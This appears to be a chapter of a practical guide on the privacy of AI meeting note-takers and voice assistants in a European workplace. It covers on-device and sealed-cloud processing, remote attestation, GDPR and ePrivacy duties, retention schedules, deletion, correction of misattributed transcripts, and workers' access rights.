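Local processing means the device itself does the analysis, so raw sound or images need not leave it. A vendor can only keep, compare or train on voices that reach it. If the firm's room device transcribes the pump meeting itself and sends the sound nowhere, the firm no longer has to ask when the vendor deletes its voice embeddings. Local processing protects people well against the vendor and anyone who breaks into the vendor's servers, but much less against the employer, who owns the device.

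### Where a meeting's data exists

The firm can process the sound from its meetings in four places. A laptop or a computer built into the room equipment can run the speech recogniser and the model that writes the summary. A server on the premises can do the same for every room and can hold a larger model. A sealed cloud is a data centre with hardware designed to keep the operator's staff from accessing the data. Outsiders can check its software, at least in part. In an ordinary cloud service, the vendor's servers handle the sound in readable form, and the customer relies on the contract to protect it.

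| Architecture | Raw audio | Transcript and summary | Logs | Who could read the content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything on the device | Device | Device | Device | The firm's administrators, a thief, malware |
| Employer's server | Device briefly, then the server | Server | Server | The firm's administrators, its IT contractor, an intruder in its network |
| Sealed cloud | Device, then encrypted server memory during the request | The same memory, then the device | A few preset measurements at the operator, the rest on the device | By design nobody at the operator; anyone with access to the device |
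| Ordinary cloud | Device briefly, then the vendor's servers | Vendor's servers | Vendor's servers | The vendor's authorised staff and subcontractors, an intruder there, authorities that can compel the vendor, the firm's administrators |

The approved minutes normally end up in the firm's document store. If that store is a cloud drive, another company holds the minutes even though the transcription was local. Similarly, a local assistant can interpret the command "Move Thursday's maintenance review to ten" on the device, but it still has to contact the calendar server to carry it out. It should send only the new time and leave out the reason for Jonas's absence.

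### Encryption in use and remote attestation

Most firms encrypt files on disk and data travelling over a network. Neither protects the sound of a meeting while an ordinary server transcribes it, because the server has to decrypt the sound into its memory first, and an administrator with full rights over the machine can copy that memory. Encryption in use protects the data in memory. The processor sets up an isolated area called an enclave, encrypts what the enclave writes to memory and decrypts it only inside the chip. The operating system outside the enclave and the administrator who controls it can read only encrypted data.

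The chip still processes unencrypted sound. Fully homomorphic encryption would let a server work on data without decrypting it, but it is far too slow for AI, according to Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues (2025) in *Private AI Compute in the Cloud*, a review Google commissioned from the security company NCC Group. They estimate that running a modern AI model takes millions to billions of times more computation than the simple tasks such methods can handle. Customers of a sealed cloud therefore have to trust the chip maker.

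They also need evidence that the vendor really uses an enclave, and that the software inside it is the software the vendor describes. Remote attestation provides this evidence in five steps:

1. When the server starts, its hardware computes a hash, h, of the software it loads. A hash is a short number that changes unpredictably if anyone alters even one bit of the software.
2. The enclave creates two matching keys. It publishes one, p, and keeps the other secret.
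3. The chip signs h and p together with a secret key, k, that only genuine chips have. The result, Sign(k; h, p), is the attestation.
4. The customer's device checks the signature, which shows that the chip is genuine, and looks for h in a list of approved software.
5. If both checks succeed, the device encrypts the audio with p. Only the enclave has the key to decrypt it.

If the vendor changes the software to keep a copy of each recording, h changes too, and the device sends nothing. But the attestation only identifies the software and does not show that it is harmless, so somebody still has to examine the code.

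The hash also covers only what the hardware measured. If the software later reads a settings file that was not measured, an attacker could change that file without changing the hash. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) gives a related warning never to trust data outside the measurement. The security company had reviewed the enclaves in which Meta runs AI on WhatsApp messages and found 28 issues, including eight of high severity that could have let attackers bypass the privacy guarantees.

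### Apple's and Google's sealed clouds

Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes servers that handle requests too demanding for a phone or laptop. The servers delete a request's data after they reply. Staff cannot log in to them remotely, and they have no general-purpose log. They can export only preset measurements that Apple has reviewed. A relay run by another company hides the user's IP address.

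Apple lists the hash of every software version in a public log, and nobody can remove an entry unnoticed. A user's device sends data only to servers whose attested software appears in the log. Researchers can download the software and look for faults. Apple gives itself up to 90 days after logging a version to publish it, so a server could run software for weeks before outsiders can examine it. They would still find a bad version eventually, which gives Apple a strong reason not to release one.

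Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) similarly promises encrypted memory, no administrator access to user data, and deletion at the end of the session. Google also publishes hashes of its software, but in November 2025 outside experts could not yet inspect the attestation evidence. Google planned to allow this in a later release.

Google's design also puts more trust in the operator. Anderson and colleagues explain that the user's device encrypts its request with a Google public key, and Google's internal systems let a server decrypt it only after checking the server's attestation. The customer has to trust Google to run this check honestly. The reviewers found strong protection against a rogue administrator but concluded that Google could still expose data if it decided to do so "as a whole organization". They also found that an attacker might be able to identify users from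 the timing of their requests, though they considered this hard to exploit. They spent 100 working days on the project and did not examine the AMD enclave platform or the phone apps.

A firm with one meeting room has to worry about both a rogue administrator and a change in the vendor's own policy. Apple's design protects better against a policy change because the customer's device performs the check.

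Apple's system has also extended to Google's data centres since the June 2026 developer conference, according to *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026). The servers there use Intel processors and NVIDIA graphics chips, according to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*. For parts that could leak user data, attestation must rely on at least two independent manufacturers, so that a fault at one is not enough to compromise it. Apple planned to phase in all the protections during a summer preview, and a buyer should confirm that they are now in place.

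Apple and Google built these systems for their own products, so an independent note-taking vendor cannot assume it may use them. It could build something similar on rented enclaves, since Google Cloud aims to make this kind of hardware broadly available. The firm should then ask whether its own device or the vendor checks the attestation, and who has examined the software. If only the vendor has done either, the enclave protects the firm from the data centre's operator but not from the vendor.

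### What local models can do

A local model has to fit into the device's memory. A model's parameters are the numbers it learned in training. If it has N of them and stores each in b bits, they take up

N × b / 8 bytes.

A model with three billion parameters at 4 bits each needs 1.5 GB of memory, which is available on a recent phone. One with thirty billion needs 15 GB, which requires a well-equipped laptop or a server. Developers often reduce the number of bits per parameter to make a model fit, which makes it somewhat less accurate.

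Speech recognition is the easiest task to move onto the device. NVIDIA released its Parakeet model for download in August 2025. The model has 600 million parameters, covers 25 European languages and needs about 2 GB of memory. In NVIDIA's own English tests, its word error rate was 1.9 per cent on clearly read audiobooks and 11.3 per cent on meetings recorded with headset microphones. At the meeting rate, a transcript of an hour of speech with 9,000 words would have about 1,000 wrong, missing or added words. Many of these errors will be trivial, but the engineers have to check the draft.

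The microphone can matter more than where the software runs. When OpenAI published its Whisper recogniser in 2022, the largest version got 16.9 per cent of words wrong in meetings recorded with headsets and 36.4 per cent with a single distant microphone. Newer models make fewer mistakes, but processing a recording in the cloud does not restore speech the microphone failed to pick up. The firm should therefore buy better microphones before it pays for a cloud service.

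A phone can also write a summary quickly. Apple reported in 2024 that its on-device model, with about three billion parameters, read a token (a word or part of one) in 0.6 milliseconds on an iPhone 15 Pro and wrote 30 tokens a second. At those speeds, the model would take about 7 seconds to read an hour's transcript of roughly 12,000 tokens and about 13 seconds to write a 400-token summary.

The harder limit is how much text a small model can process at once. The on-device model that Apple opened to app developers in 2025 could handle 4,096 tokens, including its answer. To summarise the pump meeting, an app would have to cut the transcript into at least four parts, summarise each and merge the results. If the engineers choose a pump in one part and reverse the decision in another, the merged minutes may include both decisions. A larger model on the firm's server could process the whole transcript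 at once.

Another reason to use a server is that it can support more languages. TechInformed's *Google launches Private AI Compute for cloud Gemini with on-device-level privacy* reports that Google's Recorder app for Pixel phones uses the company's sealed cloud to summarise recordings in more languages. A German-speaking firm should therefore test a local model in German, even if it works well in English.

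Small models can also interpret pictures. Google's Gemma 3n, released in 2025, accepts images and sound as well as text, and its two versions can run in about 2 and 3 GB of memory. A phone could therefore plausibly read a serial number or recognise a common part. Glasses have much smaller batteries. A 0.6 watt-hour battery would last 18 minutes if the model drew 2 watts. The glasses could instead send the picture to the technician's phone over a direct wireless link. CNIL's compendium describes a memory-aid app for smart glasses that divides the work in a similar way and uses the cloud for heavier processing, such as separating people and objects from the background.

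Apple itself uses servers for complex reasoning and for "agentic" tasks, in which a model operates other software over several steps. For this firm, such tasks would include diagnosing an unusual fault from video and then finding and ordering the spare part. The firm can process transcription, captions, simple commands and probably the minutes in the building. To settle doubtful cases, it can run a local and a cloud model on recordings of the scripted meetings it used to choose its inputs, and count the decisions, tasks and deadlines each model gets wrong.

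### Amazon's withdrawal of a local option

A manufacturer can withdraw local processing from a device people already own. Some owners of Amazon's Echo speakers could choose to have the speaker convert their requests to text and send Amazon the text instead of voice recordings. Amazon withdrew this option on 28 March 2025, explaining that new generative AI features for its assistant, Alexa, relied on the processing power of its cloud. It moved those still using the option to a setting that deletes recordings after Amazon has handled the request.

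The option was available only on three Echo models, to customers in the United States who used English, so a European employer could not have relied on it. Amazon said that very few customers had turned it on. The change still matters to buyers because it replaced a limit built into the device with a promise about how data would be handled on a server. Owners who had bought a speaker for that option could accept the change or stop using Alexa.

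Amazon's reason is plausible for an assistant that holds long conversations and operates other services, but weaker for simple requests such as setting a timer, which the same speakers had already been transcribing locally. A vendor could process simple commands on the device and send only the difficult ones to a server. The maintenance firm's contract should therefore require local processing and give the firm the right to refuse an update that ends it or to return the device for a refund. A device that needs no internet connection gives better protection, because the vendor cannot change it remotely.

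### Whether the GDPR applies to data that stays on the device

The GDPR applies even if data never leaves the device, although some vendors suggest otherwise. It covers automated processing of personal data wherever the computer is, and a recording of an engineer's voice is personal data whether it is on a laptop in the meeting room or a server in another country. The employer remains the controller because it chose the device and what to use it for.

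The firm therefore still needs a legal basis and a specific purpose. It has to inform the participants, collect no more than it needs and delete the local copies on time. Local transcription does not make it necessary to record a disciplinary hearing, and the remark about Jonas's hospital visit is still health data. Local voice recognition is still biometric identification. German co-determination also still applies, because a local device can monitor staff just as well.

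The vendors' argument is partly right about their own role. A vendor that receives no data from the device it sold is only the manufacturer, so the employer has no processor with a legal duty to help it. This changes if the device sends the vendor crash reports containing speech or if a support technician logs in remotely. The provider of a sealed cloud processes data on the employer's behalf even if its staff cannot read them, so the employer should still have a processor contract.

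Local processing reduces several risks. The GDPR restricts transfers of personal data outside the European Economic Area, and the EDPB tells controllers in its guidance to watch for such transfers when they use assistants with services located there. If the sound never leaves the building, there is no transfer to assess. The vendor also cannot train on recordings it never receives, which is more reliable than a contract clause forbidding such training.

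The effect on data breaches depends partly on whether the devices are encrypted. Suppose each of the firm's 50 devices holds recordings, and one in fifty is lost or stolen each year. Without encryption, an average of one device's recordings is exposed each year. If the recordings are instead on a vendor's server with a 1 per cent annual chance of a complete breach, the average is 0.01 × 50, or 0.5 devices' worth. On these assumed figures, unencrypted local storage is worse on average, but if disk encryption protects 95 per cent of lost devices, the local average falls to 0.05. A breach at the vendor would also expose all 50 devices' recordings at once, along with those of the vendor's other customers.

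The firm can partly check a vendor's claim that everything stays on the device. The simplest test is to disconnect the network and see whether transcription still works. This shows that the device can work offline, but not that it sends nothing once it is reconnected, so the administrator should also measure its traffic. An hour of speech compressed to 24 kilobits a second takes up about 10.8 MB, which would be noticeable in the traffic, but a transcript of that hour is small enough to be mistaken for an ordinary update check. After the test, the firm can block all the device's connections except those it needs, and allow updates only at set times when the device holds no recordings.

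### When the ePrivacy rule applies to local processing

In 2021 the EDPB left open whether Article 5(3) of the ePrivacy Directive would apply to assistants that provide some of their service locally. The EDPB's *Guidelines 2/2023 on Technical Scope of Art. 5(3) of ePrivacy Directive* (2023) largely answer the question. An app can use a device's microphone or camera without triggering the rule as long as the information stays on the device. If someone accesses the information "or any derivation" of it over the communication network, the rule may apply. The final version of October 2024 made minimal changes, according to a later update of Mondaq's *EDPB reiterates its broad reading of the cookie rule* (2023).

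Transcripts and summaries are both derived from the sound, so in the EU, Article 5(3) would still apply to an assistant that transcribes locally and uploads only the text, as Amazon's speakers did. If an employee asks for a summary from a larger model, the exception for requested services would cover the upload, but uploading usage statistics would need the user's consent.

The guidelines are less clear about storage, which the rule covers separately from access. Under them, even information held briefly in working memory counts as stored, which Mondaq criticises as a very wide reading. Someone could therefore argue that a vendor's app "stores information" whenever it writes a transcript to a laptop's disk. That argument conflicts with the passage on local apps. It would also make little practical difference, since saving a transcript at the user's request should fall under the exception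 for requested services.

It is less clear whether Article 5(3) applies when a device sends data to the firm's own server. The EDPB applies the rule to networks that offer a publicly available communication service, and it does not consider a network private just because access is limited to subscribers. A closed office network for employees probably falls outside the rule, so the room device could send sound to the server in the basement without triggering it. An engineer's laptop that reaches the same server from home over the internet is more likely to trigger it. A direct link between the glasses and a phone could also fall outside the rule, but under EDPB guidance the rule applies as soon as someone instructs the phone to pass the data on to a remote server. The GDPR covers all of these steps, whether or not Article 5(3) applies.

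The member states would keep the rule in the ePrivacy Directive. Their negotiating text of October 2026 deletes the Commission's proposal to move consent for cookies into the GDPR (Rijo, 2026, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*). They want a closed list of six purposes that need no consent.

### Recall and the employer's laptop

In May 2024 Microsoft announced Recall, a feature for a new class of Windows laptops. It saves an image of the screen every few seconds, and software on the laptop extracts the text so that users can later search for anything they have seen. Microsoft emphasised that the images stayed on the laptop, but critics objected mainly to collecting them at all. Security researchers showed that a preview version kept the extracted text in an unencrypted database, which malware running under the user's account could copy. An intruder could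 therefore take months of screen history in a few minutes, without having to watch the laptop for months.

Microsoft postponed Recall, made it optional, encrypted the stored images and required users to confirm their identity before searching them. It released the revised version in April 2025. These changes made theft much harder, but did not reduce how much Recall captures once someone turns it on. Recall still stores a colleague's private message when the recipient opens it, and the colleague has no say in this. The messaging app Signal responded in May 2025 by blocking screenshots of its window on Windows by default.

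Recall also shows why employees cannot rely on local storage alone. On company-managed laptops, Microsoft leaves the feature off by default. An administrator can make it available, but only the employee can start saving images, so an employer cannot turn it on secretly. A manager can still ask an employee to turn it on, or ask to see the history during a dispute, and the employee may not feel free to refuse.

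The employer does not need to ask for most other files on a work laptop. Its administrators can usually install software, copy folders to a backup server and reset the employee's password. They often hold the recovery key for the encrypted disk, and the firm can take the laptop back. Each of these powers has an ordinary purpose, such as repairing a fault or recovering the work of someone who has left. Together they give the employer access in practice to a transcript stored "on the employee's device". The French property company that the CNIL fined for taking screenshots of its employees' work had this kind of control over the computers.

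A server on the premises keeps recordings away from the vendor but collects everyone's in one place, under the control of the organisation whose access employees have most reason to fear. An employee worried about a manager may be better protected by a sealed cloud service that returns a summary and keeps nothing than by the firm's own server storing two years of transcripts.

The firm can limit its own access by encrypting drafts with a key that only the employee's sign-in unlocks, excluding them from backups, and giving the works council a record of each time an administrator opened someone's files. An administrator who can install software could still capture the screen when the employee opens a draft, so the works agreement should forbid this. The firm should leave Recall's screen history unavailable, since none of the purposes the firm has written down requires a record of everything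 its staff look at. The dictation tool can hold the audio of an engineer's speech in memory while it produces the text and discard the audio when the engineer saves the report.

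## Retention, access, correction and deletion

No one has to delete the dictation tool's audio manually, but many other products keep every recording until someone removes it. Article 5(1)(e) GDPR sets the rule of storage limitation, which prohibits keeping identifiable data longer than the purpose requires. The rule has exceptions for public-interest archives, research and statistics, but none of them covers recordings of a firm's old meetings.

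### Why a delete button does not replace a retention policy

Some voice assistants keep recordings and transcripts for an undefined period unless users delete them. The EDPB considers this a breach of storage limitation. Even if users can delete their data, the controller has to set a retention period for each kind of data and each purpose, and enforce it itself.

A delete button works only if someone who can press it knows about the recording and bothers to press it. In the pump meeting, one person holds the account, and the other seven may have no button. A colleague they discuss in his absence does not know there is anything to delete. If staff also used the note-taker in their video calls, the firm might record 40 meeting-hours on each of 220 working days a year. If nobody deleted anything for three years, it would hold 26,400 hours of recordings.

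The EDPB wants a maximum retention period for each set of data and each purpose. It suggests that controllers ask whether they still need the voice recording once they have the transcript and, if so, what for. After the pump meeting, the audio is useful only for checking doubtful sentences in the draft minutes, until the chair approves them.

Vendors sometimes warn that deleting data will make the assistant worse. The EDPB objects to general warnings of this kind and wants vendors to explain the effect in a clear and measurable way. For example, a vendor could state how many more words the assistant would get wrong, instead of saying that it "may become less helpful".

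### A schedule for the firm

The periods below apply to recorded project meetings, apart from the buffer, which exists only on devices with a hotword.

| Data | Purpose | Longest period | Trigger for deletion | Source of the period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buffer | Detect the hotword | A few seconds | New sound overwrites it | EDPB's description of how assistants work |
| Audio | Check the draft minutes | 3 working days | The chair approves the minutes, or the period ends | EDPB's guidelines on video devices, by analogy |
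| Transcript | Draft and correct the minutes | 3 working days | Same as the audio | Judgement |
| Summary (approved minutes) | Carry out the project | 1 year after the project ends | A date the system sets when the project closes | Judgement, subject to national record-keeping law |
| System log | Find faults and unauthorised access | 6 months | Age of the entry | French guidance on logs |
| Backup | Restore the minutes and logs after a failure | 30 days | The newest backup replaces the oldest | Judgement |
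| Training copy | None | None | The firm forbids it, and deletes any copy it finds | The firm's purpose statement |

No guidance sets a retention period for meeting audio. The closest is the EDPB's 2020 guidelines on video devices, under which controllers should delete most surveillance footage after a few days. The longer they keep it, especially beyond 72 hours, the better their reasons have to be. In the EDPB's example, the owner of a small shop would notice vandalism the same day, so keeping footage for 24 hours is normally enough, though a weekend can justify longer.

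The firm can ask the same question about a meeting recording as about a shop's surveillance footage: how soon would somebody notice that they need it? Participants are most likely to spot a mistake in the minutes while they still remember the discussion. Three working days give them time to do so, and a deputy can approve the minutes if the chair is ill. A firm whose engineers spend most of the week at customers' sites might reasonably choose five days.

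The six-month period for the log follows the CNIL's 2021 recommendation to keep logs for between six months and a year. The firm needs them that long because misuse is often discovered late. The log should record who opened a file and when, but none of the content, because it would otherwise be a second transcript kept much longer than the first.

Spoken commands need no row, because the firm does not keep them. The EDPB accepts an exception to deletion where a law requires a record. If someone buys a television by voice and then asks for deletion, the seller may keep only the proof of purchase that tax law requires, and use it only for tax. Similarly, the firm can delete pictures from the glasses when the technician closes the work order, except for a photograph that documents the repair, preferably with nobody in it.

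### How much data is exposed at any moment

If a firm records r hours a day and keeps each recording for T days, it always holds

r × T hours,

once the system has been running for at least T days. At 40 hours a day and a retention period of 30 working days, a thief who copies everything gets 1,200 hours of conversation. With a period of one day, the thief gets 40.

An intruder who stays unnoticed for another D days can also copy each new recording before the system deletes it. The total is then

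r × (T + D).

If the intrusion lasts 120 working days, or about half a year, the 30-day policy exposes 6,000 hours and the one-day policy 4,840. Short retention therefore protects people very well against a quick theft but rather poorly against a long intrusion. To protect against a long intrusion, the firm needs access controls and somebody who reads the logs.

*tl;dv (Too Lazy; Didn't Validate)* (bobdahacker, 2026) describes a fault in tl;dv, a note-taker with more than two million users, that exposed old records and calls still in progress. Anyone with an account, even a free one, could query the records of every customer's meetings. bobdahacker, a security researcher, counted 181,874 meetings by 84,312 users. Each record gave the creator's email address, the times and an identifier that worked as a link to the call. About 1,000 of the calls were in progress at any given time. The researcher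 used the links to enter two of them, one of which was a presentation by Malaysia's education ministry to more than 157 people.

The busiest month in the records was July 2025, six months before the researcher found the fault. The company may need some of these records to show customers their past meetings, but a link to a call that ended six months ago has no obvious use. Faster deletion would have removed those links, but it would not have protected the 1,000 calls in progress.

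Recordings and transcripts were private by default, so the researcher's heading, which refers to meetings "left wide open", overstates how exposed their content was. Of the 27,334 meetings the researcher checked, just over 1,000, or about 4 per cent, were public. tl;dv replied that customers had deliberately made those public, and that the organisers of the live calls had manually admitted the researcher.

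The two sides also disagree about how long the fault lasted. The researcher reported it on 28 January 2026 and wrote in February, March and July that it could still be exploited. tl;dv says there were two separate faults, and that it closed the first months earlier and the second within 24 hours of discovering it. It says its outside testers have attested to this. It shows the attestation to customers and prospective customers on request, so a buyer should ask for it. Its chief technology officer accepted blame for not answering the researcher.

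Such faults can also occur in software that a firm runs on its own servers. OSV's *CVE-2026-25058* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, describes one in Vexa, a transcription tool that firms can host themselves. Until a new version in April 2026, one of Vexa's internal addresses returned the transcript of any meeting without requiring a login. This was worse than the tl;dv fault in one respect, because it exposed the content of meetings.

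### What the firm has to delete

By the time the chair approves the minutes, there are other records of the pump meeting besides the audio file. The assistant has made a transcript, and perhaps emailed a draft to eight people and created tasks in another program. A search index stores the transcript's words and where they occur, and may still show a line about the hospital after the transcript is deleted. The firm can give each meeting an identifier and attach it to everything the software derives from the recording, so that a single instruction deletes all of it. That instruction won't delete copies people have downloaded or forwarded, so it is better to send participants a link to the draft than the text.

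In a complaint of May 2023, the US government alleged that Amazon kept children's Alexa recordings indefinitely by default. It also alleged that when parents asked for deletion, Amazon removed the audio but kept written transcripts in some of its databases. Amazon denied breaking the law and settled for $25 million. The settlement required it to delete inactive child accounts and barred it from improving its products with recordings that parents had asked it to delete.

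The case relied largely on an American law about children's data, and no court ruled on the allegations, so it is weak authority for an office in the EU. But any assistant that stores audio and text separately can have the same defect. The EDPB wants deletion controls to work on users' devices and in every remote storage system. It cites a 2019 letter from Amazon to a US senator as evidence that some designers had not provided for this.

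Backups can undo a short retention period. Suppose the firm deletes audio after one day but makes a nightly backup and keeps it for 30 days. Each recording then exists for up to 31 days, and the firm holds 40 × 31 = 1,240 hours of audio, slightly more than under the 30-day policy without backups. The firm should leave audio and transcripts out of its backups. If a disk fails, the firm loses at most three days' drafts, and the chairs have to write those minutes from memory.

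The approved minutes belong in the backup, but deleting one entry from a backup is often impractical. The UK's ICO accepts that deleted data may stay there until the next backup overwrites them, as long as the controller does not use them for anything in the meantime. The firm also needs to keep a list of the identifiers of the items it has deleted, so that it can delete them again if it restores a backup.

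A neater method is to encrypt each meeting's files with a separate key and destroy that key when the retention period ends. Every encrypted copy then becomes unreadable at once, wherever it is stored. This works only if no backup contains the keys, and text that somebody has pasted into an email stays readable.

The vendor may also have copies in crash reports, quality checks and its subcontractors' systems. Under Article 28 GDPR, the contract must require the processor to delete or return the data when the service ends. The firm should add retention periods that apply while the service is running. To test whether data is deleted on time, somebody can say an invented phrase such as "the purple gearbox" in a staged meeting and search for it after the deadline, in the firm's systems and in whatever the vendor lets customers search. This test doesn't cover the vendor's internal logs, so the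 firm has to ask for written confirmation or an audit of those.

*Transkribering inom socialtjänsten* (2026) contains advice from Sweden's data protection authority, IMY, to the municipality of Kalmar, which plans to record and summarise conversations between social workers and the people they help. IMY calls for encryption, regular reviews of who has had access, and clear deletion routines that the municipality can check. A public authority has different legal bases and documentation duties from a private firm, but this part of the advice applies to both.

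A lawsuit can suspend deletion, because an organisation under a legal hold must keep material that may be evidence even if its retention schedule would remove it. In May 2025 a US court ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that users had deleted, because they might matter in a copyright case brought by the New York Times. The duty to keep newly deleted conversations lasted until September and did not affect business customers whose agreements provided that OpenAI stored nothing. A court could likewise override a vendor's promise to a European firm to delete recordings after 30 days, although it could not order the vendor to preserve recordings that no longer exist.

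### Removing a voice from a trained model

Deleting a training file does not change a model already trained on it. The EDPB lets providers keep a finished model after someone withdraws consent, but tells them to avoid models that would prevent them from stopping the processing or respecting people's rights. If the training was unlawful from the start, an authority may order measures that include deleting the model itself, according to an EDPB opinion of December 2024.

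Retraining a large model without one engineer's voice would be very expensive. Lucas Bourtoule and colleagues proposed a cheaper method in *Machine Unlearning* (2021). The developer divides the training data into, say, 20 parts, trains a separate small model on each and combines their answers. To remove one recording, the developer retrains only the model that used it, which takes about a twentieth of the work. The saving shrinks as requests accumulate. If 20 requests arrive together and fall at random, they affect on average

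20 × (1 − 0.95²⁰) ≈ 13 of the 20 models.

Each small model also learns from less data, which can make the combined answers less accurate. A firm that buys a finished product can hardly find out whether the vendor uses this method. Training copies are therefore the only entry in the schedule for which any retention period would be a mistake.

### Correcting a misattributed sentence

Suppose the software confuses two voices, and the draft minutes record that Jonas agreed to bypass the safety lock for a test run when in fact another engineer agreed to it. Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, covers such errors in *AI Voice Transcription (II)* (published in Spanish on 20 April 2026, also available in English). In its example, a system transcribes the surname "Schindler" as "Hitler".

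The AEPD treats a wrong attribution in a transcript as more than a technical failure. A transcript attributes statements to particular people, so the principle of accuracy applies, and Article 16 GDPR obliges the controller to correct a wrong attribution without undue delay. Transcription software is known to make mistakes, so the controller may not simply wait for complaints. The AEPD suggests warning people about the software's limits, having a person check the text and setting up an easy way to correct it. The AEPD gave this guidance in blog posts, which are not binding, but Inside Privacy expects it to be relevant well beyond Spain.

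The right to correction lets people fix a record that misreports what they said, but not change what they actually said. In a 2017 case about an accountancy exam, the CJEU held that a candidate cannot use this right to change wrong answers, because the answers accurately show what the candidate knew at the time. An engineer who said "Tuesday" but meant "Thursday" therefore cannot insist on changing a verbatim transcript. The chair should still write "Thursday" in the minutes, because their purpose is to tell people when to do the work.

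An error can be corrected only after someone notices it. IMY warns that social workers may check summaries badly because they understand too little about AI, trust the system too much or work with poor tools and routines. It wants Kalmar to give them training and enough time. A transcript of an hour's discussion has 9,000 words, which take 40 minutes to read at 225 words a minute. If all eight engineers read the whole transcript, checking it takes more than five hours of staff time.

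Participants will not check everything, so the software should make a partial check easy. It can show each participant the decisions and tasks that carry their name and link each one to the relevant few seconds of audio. Jonas sees the sentence about the lock, listens and corrects it in a minute. The correction then has to reach every copy. Article 19 GDPR requires the controller to inform anyone to whom it has disclosed the data, unless this is impossible or involves disproportionate effort. A customer who received the minutes therefore has to receive the correction too.

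If Jonas notices the error only after a month, the audio has been deleted and nobody can check the sentence against it. The firm can instead ask the others who were there. While it checks, Jonas can demand under Article 18 that it stop using the disputed sentence for anything except legal claims and a few other purposes. If the participants' memories differ, the minutes should note that Jonas disputes the sentence.

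### Access when several people speak

Under Article 15 GDPR, anyone can ask a controller for a copy of their personal data, and the controller normally has a month to respond. A meeting recording also contains other people's data, and under Article 15(4) the copy must not adversely affect the rights of others. An employer might conclude that it can refuse whenever a colleague's voice is on the recording, which would exclude almost every meeting from the right of access.

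The AEPD rejects this. A person's answer often makes sense only with the question that prompted it, so the copy may have to include what others said. The controller may not refuse every request for video just because third parties appear in it, when it could protect them by blurring the images or in some other way. The same reasoning applies to audio. If an engineer asks for her part of the pump meeting, the firm can give her what she said, along with the questions and replies, and remove the remark about Jonas's hospital visit.

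Replacing her colleagues' names with labels like "Speaker 3" would protect them very little, since she was in the room and can tell who said what. Replacing the names makes more sense if she might pass the text on to a lawyer or a journalist. The firm has to judge this passage by passage, and may conclude that it has to leave out a few sentences.

According to the AEPD, the controller satisfies the right of access by providing the content of the information, so a transcript will often be enough. But the CJEU held in 2023 that a copy must reproduce the data faithfully. When the transcript's accuracy is in dispute, only the audio meets that standard, and the firm should let the engineer hear it if it still exists.

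Jonas also has a right of access, even though he never attended the meeting in which colleagues mentioned him. To answer him, the firm has to search every transcript for his name, and perhaps for nicknames. This takes minutes if the firm keeps transcripts for only three days, but if it keeps them for several years, somebody has to read hundreds of passages and decide in each case whose privacy matters more.

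The AEPD also points to the EU's Data Act, which lets users of connected products obtain the data those products generate. The "user" of the glasses is whoever owns or rents them, normally the firm. The firm could use the Data Act to get event logs from the manufacturer, but a technician who wants to see them will usually have to ask the firm under the GDPR.

In its January 2026 post, *AI voice transcription*, the AEPD wants people to learn before the recording starts about their rights and any difficulty they may have in getting data corrected or erased. Its April post adds the retention periods for the voice recording and the transcript. The firm can put these periods in the meeting invitation: "We delete the audio and transcript when the chair approves the minutes, and after three working days at the latest."

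### When a worker needs the recording

Early deletion can harm the people it is meant to protect. Suppose the engineer warned in the pump meeting that the test run was dangerous, but the minutes do not mention her warning. Two weeks later there is an accident and the firm dismisses her. The audio would have proved that she gave the warning, but the firm had already deleted it on schedule.

An employer may have its own reasons to prefer short retention periods. In the United States, parties to a lawsuit can demand transcripts in legal discovery, as Mondaq notes. beSpacific's *All Those A.I. Note Takers?* (2026), a digest of a New York Times article, reports that AI note takers make lawyers nervous because they preserve jokes and statements that the speaker corrected a moment later. A company that deletes everything quickly protects its staff from having their remarks archived, and also reduces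 the evidence that could be used against it.

The firm still should not keep every recording just in case. At 40 hours a day, it records 8,800 hours a year. If one dispute a year depends on a single hour, the firm would be storing 8,799 hours of other people's conversation to preserve that hour. Managers could search the archive long before any worker's lawyer did. Under Recital 64 of the GDPR, controllers also should not keep data solely to answer possible requests.

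The GDPR already contains a better tool in Article 18(1)(c), which lets a person who needs data for a legal claim require the controller to keep them after the controller no longer needs them. The controller may then store the data but generally not use them for anything else. In the meeting software, this could be a "hold" button that every participant can press until the audio expires. Pressing it would move the recording to a locked store that a manager and a member of the works council can open only together. The hold would end after three months unless someone has begun a claim or asks for an extension. In Germany an employee normally has three weeks to challenge a dismissal in court, so three months leaves a margin.

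A request for access should also pause deletion. If the engineer asks for the recording on the second day, the firm has a month to reply, but the schedule deletes the audio on the third. The firm could otherwise defeat every such request by waiting. The firm should also pause deletion on its own initiative once it can foresee a dispute, for example after an accident, and it should not preserve only the recordings that favour it.

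None of this helps someone who learns only after two weeks that a sentence mattered. The minutes have to cover that case as far as possible. If every participant can add a short dissent to the minutes before they are approved, the engineer's warning stays on record for as long as the project lasts. In a disciplinary hearing, the signed notes provide this record.

### The Omnibus proposal on access requests

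The European Commission's Digital Omnibus, which Parliament and the member states are still considering, could make it harder for workers to obtain such evidence. Under the proposal, a controller could refuse an access request, or charge for it, if the person abuses the right for purposes other than protecting their data. To treat a request as excessive, the controller would need only reasonable grounds for believing that it was.

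At present, people do not have to give a reason for requesting access. In 2023 the CJEU held that a dentist had to give a patient a first copy of his dental records free of charge. The patient suspected a mistake and was considering a claim, a purpose unrelated to data protection. An engineer who asks for a transcript to contest her dismissal is in much the same position. Under the Commission's wording, her employer could argue that she is abusing the right. She could reply that seeking evidence is not abuse, but she might have to argue this in court, perhaps after the deadline for her dismissal claim.

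Uber drivers have used access requests in disputes about their work. In 2021 Uber argued before an Amsterdam court that drivers were abusing the right of access because they and their union also wanted evidence for legal proceedings, and the court rejected that argument. The European Trade Union Institute criticises the Omnibus partly out of concern for such requests. The Commission proposed the Omnibus without a full impact assessment (Turki, 2026, *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover*), so there is no official estimate of how many requests employers could refuse.

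The institute has close ties to the trade unions, and employers have a genuine complaint too. Some people make requests mainly to create work for the employer and so raise the price of a settlement, and a demand for every mention of one person in five years of transcripts could occupy a small personnel department for weeks. But the GDPR already allows controllers to refuse manifestly unfounded or excessive requests, and much of the remaining work depends on how much the employer chose to keep. A firm that deletes its transcripts after three days has little to search and can answer the engineer without asking why she wants to know. It can promise this in the works agreement even if the proposal becomes law, because the new rule would allow employers to refuse but not require them to.

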